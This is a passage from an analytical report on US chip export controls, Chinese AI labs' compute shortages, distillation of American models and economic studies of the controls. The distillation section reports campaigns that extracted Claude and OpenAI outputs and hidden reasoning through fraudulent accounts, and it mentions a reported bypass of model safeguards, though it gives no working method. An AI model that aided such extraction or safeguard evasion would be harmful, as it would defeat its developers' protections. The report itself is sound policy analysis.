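| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | not in the announcement | 2.1 × 10²⁵ if it used as many as V4-Pro |

V4-Flash took about three-quarters as much computation to train as V3. Yet before any further training, it beat V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's own tests. This is good evidence that efficiency has improved.

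Training V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as training V3. Frontier training compute grew about eightfold over the 16 months between them, if it kept to its average of fivefold a year. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, took nearly a hundred times as much computation as V4-Pro. Allowing for five months of growth at that rate reduces the ratio to about 50. That is still far above the sixfold gap between US and Chinese total compute, partly because DeepSeek shares China's chips with other companies.

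By the theory's formula, a 50-fold shortage of compute would put V4-Pro 12 to 17 months behind. CAISI measured a gap of eight months, and DeepSeek claims three to six, based on reasoning tests. DeepSeek therefore seems to have gained a good deal from sources other than its own chips, such as published research or the outputs of stronger models.

If Kimi K3 used as much data as V4-Pro, and its chips ran as efficiently as V3's, its pretraining took about 17 million H800-hours. The same training would take more than two and a half years on the 750 H100s that a Chinese customer can rent without a licence under the November rule.

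Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on H800s, according to InfoQ (2025). Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3, according to a report in The Information summarised in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). According to the notes to its own test results, Moonshot used H20s for two tests designed for other Nvidia chips, including the H100, presumably because its engineers had H20s to hand.

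Chip scarcity has also changed what engineers work on. Moonshot says an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. Faster kernels let a lab get more computing from the chips it already has.

### Training on Huawei's chips

Large training runs on Huawei's Ascend chips are possible. In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of them. By the same rule, that run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than V4-Pro's pretraining. But Huawei had its own engineers to solve any problems, and Pangu Ultra was a dense model, which is simpler to spread across many chips than a mixture-of-experts model.

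The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its offices. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for serving users.

By April 2026, Huawei had said that DeepSeek used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) reported that outsiders did not know how the work was divided. Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek had avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely by training V4 on Ascend, but neither company's statement supports that. Huawei's claim covers only Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, and "part" of the training could have been a short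 final stage.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, is the most detailed public account of training on Ascend. It describes how the institute's engineers further trained the finished V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs to improve it at planning and scheduling problems. Using openly available software, they got only 11.67% of the chips' theoretical speed. After rewriting kernels and reorganising the work, they reached 34.22%, about what DeepSeek got from its H800s in 2024.

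Repeating V4-Pro's pretraining in 90 days would take about 14,000 910Cs at the lower rate and 4,900 at the higher one. Huawei says its customers have installed far more 910Cs than that. A run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would take about 470,000 even at the higher rate, and efficiency usually falls as clusters grow.

The institute also found that sparse attention, one of DeepSeek's main ways of reducing computation, is poorly suited to Ascend chips. It took about a quarter of the chips' computing time, more than all the ordinary matrix multiplication. The chips spent most of that time fetching scattered pieces of data while their arithmetic units sat idle. Rewriting the kernels made the main sparse-attention steps only 9% to 24% faster. A design that reduces the number of operations can therefore save less time on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's.

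Serving a model to users is easier than training it. A company can run many separate copies of the model, each on a few dozen chips, and if one copy fails, the others keep working. In training, thousands of chips must stay synchronized, and one failure can stop them all. The chips must also calculate how every parameter should change, which takes more memory and an extra set of kernels.

Errors in training are also harder to trace. DeepSeek's engineers describe sudden jumps in V4's loss that kept recurring after they restarted training from an earlier point. They had written their software to give exactly the same result every time, partly to help track down faults in hardware or code. On a less mature platform, engineers have more possible causes to rule out when a run goes wrong.

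TrendForce reports that Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads all had V4 running on their chips the day it was released. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an analyst told the state-run Global Times that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many inference tasks. However, a developer whose model runs on these chips may still lack enough of them to offer it cheaply. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash, although V4-Pro has less than four times as many active parameters. It blamed a shortage of high-end computing and expected the price to drop sharply when Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived.

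### The delays reported in November 2026

On 26 November, a week after the remote-access rule took effect, Reuters reported that two leading Chinese developers faced delays, citing anonymous people familiar with the companies (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

Two of them said that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One said that American companies' safeguards against distillation had helped delay the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. Z.ai hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, but the same person said that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

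The rule can't have caused much of the delay so far, because it was only a week old. Delays of a few weeks are also common in software. The longer delay is one person's forecast. Existing large suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule alone would not stop a training run due to finish in December. It could still stop the run indirectly if data centres drop Chinese customers early.

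Moonshot's reported problem may be more serious. It expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 at the earliest instead of around January. If K4 needs a fixed amount of computing, and the supply of computing determines how long it takes to develop, a doubled interval implies that Moonshot gets about half its computing from abroad. That is plausible, since foreign chips were reportedly important for Kimi K3.

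If Moonshot replaced its model every year instead of every six months, its average lag would grow by about three months, because its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This assumes that each new model still came equally close to the frontier on release. The lag would grow by more if it didn't.

Both companies can improve their existing models in the meantime. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an earlier model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro likewise reused K3's base. Such upgrades don't require a new pretraining run, although heavy reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing.

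Some of Moonshot's actions support the anonymous account. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) relayed a report that K4 would be much larger than K3 and that Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips. Moonshot then dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week Washington announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

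The Business Times quotes a late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, more than ten times the number the rule allows without a licence. Moonshot chose not to wait for its supplier to apply for a licence.

### What Chinese AI leaders say they lack

eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports what several prominent researchers said about the gap at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated that American labs had 10 to 100 times the computing resources of Chinese labs. He said Chinese companies were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took up most of their compute, while OpenAI and others poured theirs into next-generation research.

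Lin's ratio is much higher than the national one, but it is consistent with the 23-fold gap between OpenAI's research compute budget and Z.ai's. Chip use at Chinese companies, as he describes it, also differs from that at Anthropic, which spends less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers.

Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, warned that the gap might be widening, because American companies have many unreleased models. He also hoped young researchers would face less pressure to keep delivering products.

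Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic and thought a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to five years. He agreed that China needed better chipmaking, but he also wanted wider business use of AI and more basic research. He said Chinese researchers were expert at getting the most out of few chips but lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". If he is right, more chips would help Chinese laboratories follow faster but would not be enough to put them ahead. However, the chip shortage may discourage risk-taking, since a failed experiment uses up a larger share of a laboratory's computing budget when it has few chips.

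Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times in November that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". He cited the high cost of large training clusters and named advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck in making chips. The newspaper usually stresses China's progress, which makes the admission more credible.

Moonshot's finances suggest that the company is short of both money and chips. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 and had more than $200 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Fortune. Kimi K3's estimated pretraining run would cost about $35 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the company could pay for a much larger one. In November it was ready to pay for chips but lacked permission to use them. But even without export controls, Moonshot could not have matched OpenAI's 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion.

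A third view is that data matters more. Reuters' source blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on Z.ai's difficulty in learning from American models' answers, which supports this view.

Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate the shortage. They can blame it for a disappointing model and cite it when asking for state support. It also makes good results look more impressive, as DeepSeek's $5.576 million training cost did. Research leaders also tend to want more compute, however much they have.

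Chinese developers also have reasons to play down the chip shortage. Investors and customers want to know that the next model will arrive on time, and Beijing wants to hear that domestic chips work. A company that has used smuggled chips has good reason not to disclose what it trained on. Huawei sells more chips if people believe that DeepSeek can train on them.

Decisions that cost a company money are more reliable evidence than its remarks. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within four days of launching Kimi K3, citing demand and a shortage of computing power. That meant turning away paying customers when interest was at its height. A surge in demand can overwhelm even a company with plenty of chips, but Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3 even though it had already set the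 price at $15 per million output tokens, more than three times what Z.ai charged for GLM-5.2.

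## Distillation and access to American models

Chinese models trail American ones by less than China's shortage of chips would suggest. One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. CAISI measured a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4-Pro, while the theory's formula gives 12 to 17. Outside help, including published research, would explain the difference if it multiplied DeepSeek's effective compute by about four to eight.

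### How one answer saves computing power

Suppose a developer wants its model to repair a difficult kind of software fault. In reinforcement learning, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has to generate about 100 solutions to get one worth learning from. A teacher model that succeeds half the time needs about two attempts, which run on its owner's chips, and the student's developer can reuse the good solution in training as often as it likes. A former Alibaba engineer described this saving as the attraction of distillation for companies short of computing power, in a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

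According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), developers use teacher models to write new practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade the student model's attempts, as well as to answer questions. A capable grader matters most when no simple test can check the work, such as when a model rewrites a large program in another language while keeping every feature.

Training on the teacher's answers is cheap. In February 2026 Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that these exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. For a student the size of V4-Pro, training on 400 billion tokens would take:

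6 × 49 billion active parameters × 400 billion tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about 1% of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. The 750 H100s that a Chinese customer can rent without a licence could supply it in five days. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and that this strengthens the case for controlling them. The student model needs many chips for pretraining and any later reinforcement learning, but few for learning from the answers.

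### What the student learns

Distillation transfers particular skills better than general ability, because the student model is trained only on the tasks its developer thought to include. CNAS observes that Chinese models come close to American ones at repairing software but trail on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would spending scarce chips on skills that customers pay for.

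A teacher model's reasoning, the working it writes out before answering, is more valuable to a student model than the answer alone. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tested how much a student loses by learning from summaries instead of the full reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's results, and *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports OpenAI's.

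| Test of the student | Teacher | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting known software flaws) | GPT-6 Astra class | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro (cybersecurity) | GPT-6 Astra class | 30.6% | 38.4% |

OpenAI's student models started from the same model and went through light reinforcement learning after distillation. The table shows their scores with the largest reasoning budget. With a much smaller budget, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% to 13.6%.

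Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro and the student trained on full reasoning scored 13.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised the first student's score by 29 points, more than twice the initial gap between the two. A developer with enough chips for its own reinforcement learning can therefore probably recover much of what it loses when American companies hide their models' reasoning. Both students learned from a teacher, so these results don't measure how well a student would do without one.

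A follower that relies on distillation tends to stay behind because it can't learn from a model until it has access to it. It can start collecting answers almost immediately. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But the follower must then train and test its own model while the leader works on the next one. The follower can overtake its teacher at some tasks through its own reinforcement learning, or by combining lessons from several teachers. To lead more generally, it would need new ideas of its own, and researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned in 2024 that relying too much on distillation could stifle them.

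### The evidence of distillation in China

Those researchers had used the technique themselves. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. Their paper is one of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents that Reuters reviewed in November 2026.

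In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan reported training a smaller model on plans that GPT-4o wrote for teams of AI agents working on programming problems.

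AsiaOne also reports that eight Chinese government agencies encouraged distillation in a January 2026 policy package for manufacturing. The government documents contain no instruction to copy American models. The review is good evidence that distillation is common in China, but weaker evidence of how Chinese companies trained their best models, because its examples mostly concern small models and some of the teacher models were old by the time the researchers published.

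American companies' accusations bear more directly on that. Anthropic has published these figures for exchanges with Claude:

| Company accused | Anthropic's disclosure in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June | over 28.8 million |
| Moonshot | September | over 23 million |

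The June figure comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, and the last comes from Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). The two Moonshot figures may overlap. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distillation, according to The Hacker News (2026). ClawBeat's summary of that article attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, which would be far larger than any figure in the table.

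Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and they don't measure how many answers the companies used in training. But Anthropic gave some grounds for its February accusations, saying that some details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and others led to specific DeepSeek researchers.

The February figures are much stronger evidence against MiniMax than against DeepSeek. CNAS calculates that even a third of all the extracted tokens would far exceed the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's exchanges contained only 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the estimate for R1.

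DeepSeek may have distilled more from other models. In February OpenAI told Congress that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had circumvented its access restrictions, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in early July. More than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July. According to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had already released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the campaign cannot have contributed much to that model.

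### Washington's accusation and Beijing's reply

In September 2026 three American security agencies made the broadest accusation, in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and a smaller developer, StepFun (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and do not estimate how much it improved any model.

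The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Chinese officials had made a similar defence at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

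The ministry is right that distillation is standard. American laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and OpenAI sells tools for doing so. The American complaint is about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems, and Anthropic says the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to obtain those outputs. The outputs are equally useful for training with or without permission.

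### The dispute over its weight

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts could be right if distillation was the largest single cause but the other factors together mattered more.

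Each side has an interest in how the Chinese gains are explained. If they came from American models, they are not evidence that chip controls have failed. Anthropic, which supports the controls, makes this argument. Chinese companies want credit for their own engineering.

CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep distilling American models if they gained little from it. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". This is evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much. SCSP acknowledges real gains in Chinese engineering and warns that benchmark scores can't separate them from the effects of distillation.

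The theory's formula gives a rough upper limit on how much distillation helped V4-Pro. If distillation accounted for all the outside help, the model would have been four to nine months further behind without it. If it accounted for half, on a logarithmic scale, the difference would be two to five months. Either difference would be large compared with the measured lag of eight months, but neither would mean that DeepSeek could not build a capable model by itself.

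The best way to measure how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. Outsiders have neither the data nor the unfinished model, and CNAS expects such an experiment to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It recommends smaller controlled experiments, more study of what Chinese developers say to one another, and investigation of the companies that resell access to American models.

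The next Chinese models may provide better evidence. If distillation was the main reason the gap narrowed, they should fall behind most at programming, reasoning and agent tasks, which the reported campaigns targeted. A chip shortage should hurt pretraining more. Outsiders could test both predictions on open-weight models, especially if the developers also publish versions from before the later stages of training. But the two effects may be hard to separate, because the rental rule took effect while American companies were strengthening their safeguards, and Chinese developers may change their priorities in response to either.

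### How American companies and Washington have restricted access

Anthropic refuses to sell in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Urwin's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together against distillation in April 2026. From 20 November, OpenAI required companies to get approval before reselling direct access to its models. Its new terms explicitly prohibit using its models to create, select or grade training material for competing models.

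Technical safeguards have also improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that new measures cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. OpenAI tested its models against six AI attackers that tried to extract reasoning from earlier answers. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI did not publish how often the new safeguards block legitimate requests. Anthropic puts its own rate below 0.1%.

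These tests measure how well the companies protect hidden reasoning. A customer who gets past the account checks can still collect ordinary answers and summaries. Anthropic's student model, trained on summaries, reached 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

In June 2026, the US government directly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities and a reported way of bypassing their safeguards, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models on 12 June and let them return on 1 July. The restriction responded to a security problem and ended in less than three weeks, so it was not a lasting barrier to distillation.

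The three security agencies say Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on general release for only about 18 days before K3 came out, which casts some doubt on how much Moonshot could have learned from it. That could have been enough time to collect answers for a late stage of training, but hardly for pretraining.

Congress is considering a more permanent measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign organisations that extract models' capabilities. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in April. In November OpenAI said it supported legislation of this kind, along with stronger chip controls.

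### Whether closing the models adds to the chip controls

Chip controls and limits on distillation reinforce each other, because a developer that loses access to the model it distills from has to generate and grade more training material on its own chips. By the theory's formula, halving the outside help a Chinese developer gets would lengthen its lag by two to three months, the same effect as doubling its compute shortage. The Business Times reported that stronger safeguards had already slowed Z.ai and Moonshot.

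When one American model becomes harder to distill, Chinese developers can switch to another teacher model. Reuters' sources, cited by Constantin, say Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. If the new teacher is three months behind the old one, Moonshot loses up to three months on the skills it copies, and less on those where Google or Meta matches the leaders. Chinese companies can also learn from American open-weight models and from one another, so a capability that one company extracts can spread to the rest.

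Every company with a leading model would have to protect it to close off distillation, and that costs money because distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing to sell them trillions of tokens.

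## Economic studies: whether controls slow or speed China's chip industry

Chinese developers get smuggled chips, rented chips and model answers to train on from foreigners who could stop supplying them. How long the controls hold China back therefore depends on how soon Chinese companies can make the hardware themselves. Analysts disagree about whether the controls slow or speed that up.

Supporters of export controls argue that a factory without the best machines makes fewer and worse chips, earns less from them and learns more slowly. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) called for keeping the controls to preserve the American lead.

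Critics argue that the controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. Chinese internet companies used to prefer Nvidia, so Huawei had few large customers for its AI chips. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends those customers to Huawei. Their money pays for its research, and their engineers find faults in its software. CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) made this case three months after the first chip controls. It warned that Washington was giving up its long-term leverage over Chinese AI. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* names Huawei as the main beneficiary.

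Both arguments can be right, because the controls cover different products. Restrictions on chips bring Huawei customers, but restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory keep it from making enough chips for them. Huawei could not meet domestic demand in 2026, so more customers could raise its prices and profits that year but could barely increase its output. A guaranteed market helps mainly by funding later factories and research.

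### Who lost the business and who gained it

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. It compared them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to any blacklisted company. The comparison covered the three years before and after each blacklisting.

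The affected suppliers cut more ties than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not blacklisted, and began 60% to 68% fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would pass the goods on or be blacklisted next. Within three years the suppliers had not found replacement customers in the United States or allied countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, relative to the comparison group.

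Their share prices also fell by 2.5% within 20 days, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. That is an average of $857 million per company, or about $130 billion for all 156. These figures are losses in market value, not a year's lost sales.

The blacklisted Chinese companies ended up with about as many suppliers as before, because Chinese companies took the place of American ones. The blacklisted companies' existing suppliers from other countries also earned more. But supplier counts don't measure quality, and a company that replaces Nvidia with a Chinese designer has the same number of suppliers but weaker chips. Most of the data also predate the country-wide chip controls of October 2022.

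Investors seem to have expected Chinese suppliers to gain. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a draft marked very preliminary, found that when BIS blacklisted a company, shares in its Chinese suppliers rose while shares in American suppliers fell.

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) used monthly trade data to study controls that the United States imposed alone in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*. American chip exports fell, but exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. In the short run, this weakens both the argument that controls slow China's chip industry and the argument that they speed it up, because foreign companies were still selling tools to Chinese factories and Chinese toolmakers still had to compete with them.

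*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete break in semiconductor trade between the United States and China. American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. On these figures, most of the sales American companies lost would go to companies in allied economies. AI chips are probably an exception, because few companies outside the United States and China sell them.

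Long wants to keep controls to a minimum because lost sales reduce the money available for research. An article in Lawfare describes the controls as a tax on the companies whose lead they are meant to protect. But CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence of harm. The AI boom makes that result more likely. Nvidia is thriving with hardly any Chinese sales, so it can't be short of money for research, but a supplier of older chips or tools might be.

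CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the New York Fed study's authors, accepts that American companies lose sales because of the controls but argues that their position relative to competitors matters more. By that standard, the worst outcome is for foreign competitors to supply China instead, which is roughly what Bonnet and colleagues found for tools.

### What blacklisting did to Chinese companies

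Hayakawa and Yang (2025) found in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* that Washington was more likely to blacklist productive companies and those with large subsidies. Such companies might have grown faster than others anyway, so simply comparing blacklisted companies with the rest could make the blacklist appear to have caused that growth.

Hayakawa and Yang therefore matched blacklisted companies with others that had similar productivity, capital per worker, state ownership and past subsidies. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, World Bank, 2024) matched companies in the same sector by their patent history. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared each group of newly blacklisted companies with companies that BIS had not blacklisted by then, giving more weight to the most similar ones.

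| Study | Sample | Effect of blacklisting |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Companies with regular patenting, blacklisted 2013–2019 | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturing and IT companies, 2015–2022 | No significant change in research spending; assets down about 6%; subsidies up about 23% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 blacklisted companies, public and private, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, jobs down 33%, assets down 36% |

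The fall in patents came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Those without such partners filed more patents than before. This suggests that blacklisting hurt companies more by cutting them off from people with expertise than by depriving them of parts. The 10% of companies with the most valuable patents in their industries lost less.

Cao and colleagues also looked at companies that BIS had not blacklisted. Patenting by these companies fell slightly in the fields where blacklisted companies worked and in fields that build on blacklisted companies' technology, but rose modestly in the fields that supply them with technology. If the critics are right, companies making tools, materials and design software should show such a rise.

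Other researchers report that blacklisting leads companies to do more research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that it raised research intensity, or research spending relative to company size, by 16.58% in the following year. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* finds more patent applications and research among publicly traded companies. Hayakawa and Yang suspect that many such results reflect a fall in company size. If a company's assets shrink by 6% and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity rises by about 6% although it does no more research. A 6% fall in assets could explain only part of a 16.58% rise.

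The 58% fall in revenue is surprisingly large given that Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in income, but the two studies used very different samples. Before blacklisting, the average company that Albertson and colleagues studied had about 700 million yuan in revenue and 640 employees. By comparison, Huawei spent 161.5 billion yuan on research in 2022, up from 101.5 billion in 2018, the year before BIS blacklisted it. The average effect on mid-sized companies is a poor guide to the effect on Huawei and SMIC, which largely determine how many AI chips China makes.

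Albertson and colleagues also found no effect on solvency, and concluded that blacklisting shrinks companies but usually doesn't close them. But they only included companies with at least three years of accounts after blacklisting, so most companies that failed quickly would be missing. They had enough data for only 149 of 1,227 blacklisted companies.

The effect of subsidies is the hardest to separate from that of the controls. Subsidies rose mainly for companies facing a presumption of denial, and only in the first year. Any research that resulted from them counts as an effect of the controls only if Beijing paid because Washington had blacklisted the companies. Matching companies by past subsidies does not show whether it did. Cao and colleagues adjust for changes that affect a whole sector in a given year, which accounts for general support for chipmaking but not for money aimed at particular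 companies.

Another limitation of all three studies is that they compare blacklisted companies with other Chinese companies. If the controls spur the whole industry, both groups change, and the comparison doesn't capture that effect. The critics' argument is largely about this industry-wide effect.

### A test from 2007

An older rule allows a cleaner comparison. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting exports to China of goods in 77 customs categories that had both civilian and military uses. After objections, it dropped 18 categories and restricted the other 59 in June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the ones BIS dropped. The rule came years before China's national chip fund, so the fund cannot explain the early results.

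The affected companies' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. Through 2013, the companies increased research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison group. Privately owned companies accounted for most of the increase.

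Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361% more patents in the restricted technologies. They had filed so few before that this increase is about seven extra applications a year for every 100 suppliers. The researchers had to identify the suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, so a company that entered the business because of the rule would count as having been a supplier all along. This may exaggerate the effect.

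The results vary with the method. When Liu and colleagues matched companies one to one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, but the rise in patents remained significant. Under another method, the rise in total patents lost significance too. BIS had considered whether other countries sold each product, so the goods it kept on the list may have been harder to replace than those it dropped. Companies importing the listed goods would then have had more reason to do research.

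Even if the study's findings are correct, they support both sides. The affected companies did more research, but they imported far less of what they needed and their sales fell by 3.4%. Patent applications also don't show that a company can make a working product. Many companies could try to make substitutes for the goods restricted in 2007, whereas only ASML sells EUV machines.

### Beijing's response

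China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and announced its "Made in China 2025" programme in 2015. The controls can't have caused the whole effort, though they probably enlarged it. The fund's third phase, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two phases combined. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes the result as a "more unified, urgent, and technologically ambitious push" for self-sufficiency, with Chinese toolmakers gaining market share.

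Beijing has also used mandates to create demand for Chinese chips and chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and in December that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The second rule may matter more for self-sufficiency, because toolmakers need chipmakers willing to try unproven machines. But it could slow chip production for a while if those machines perform badly.

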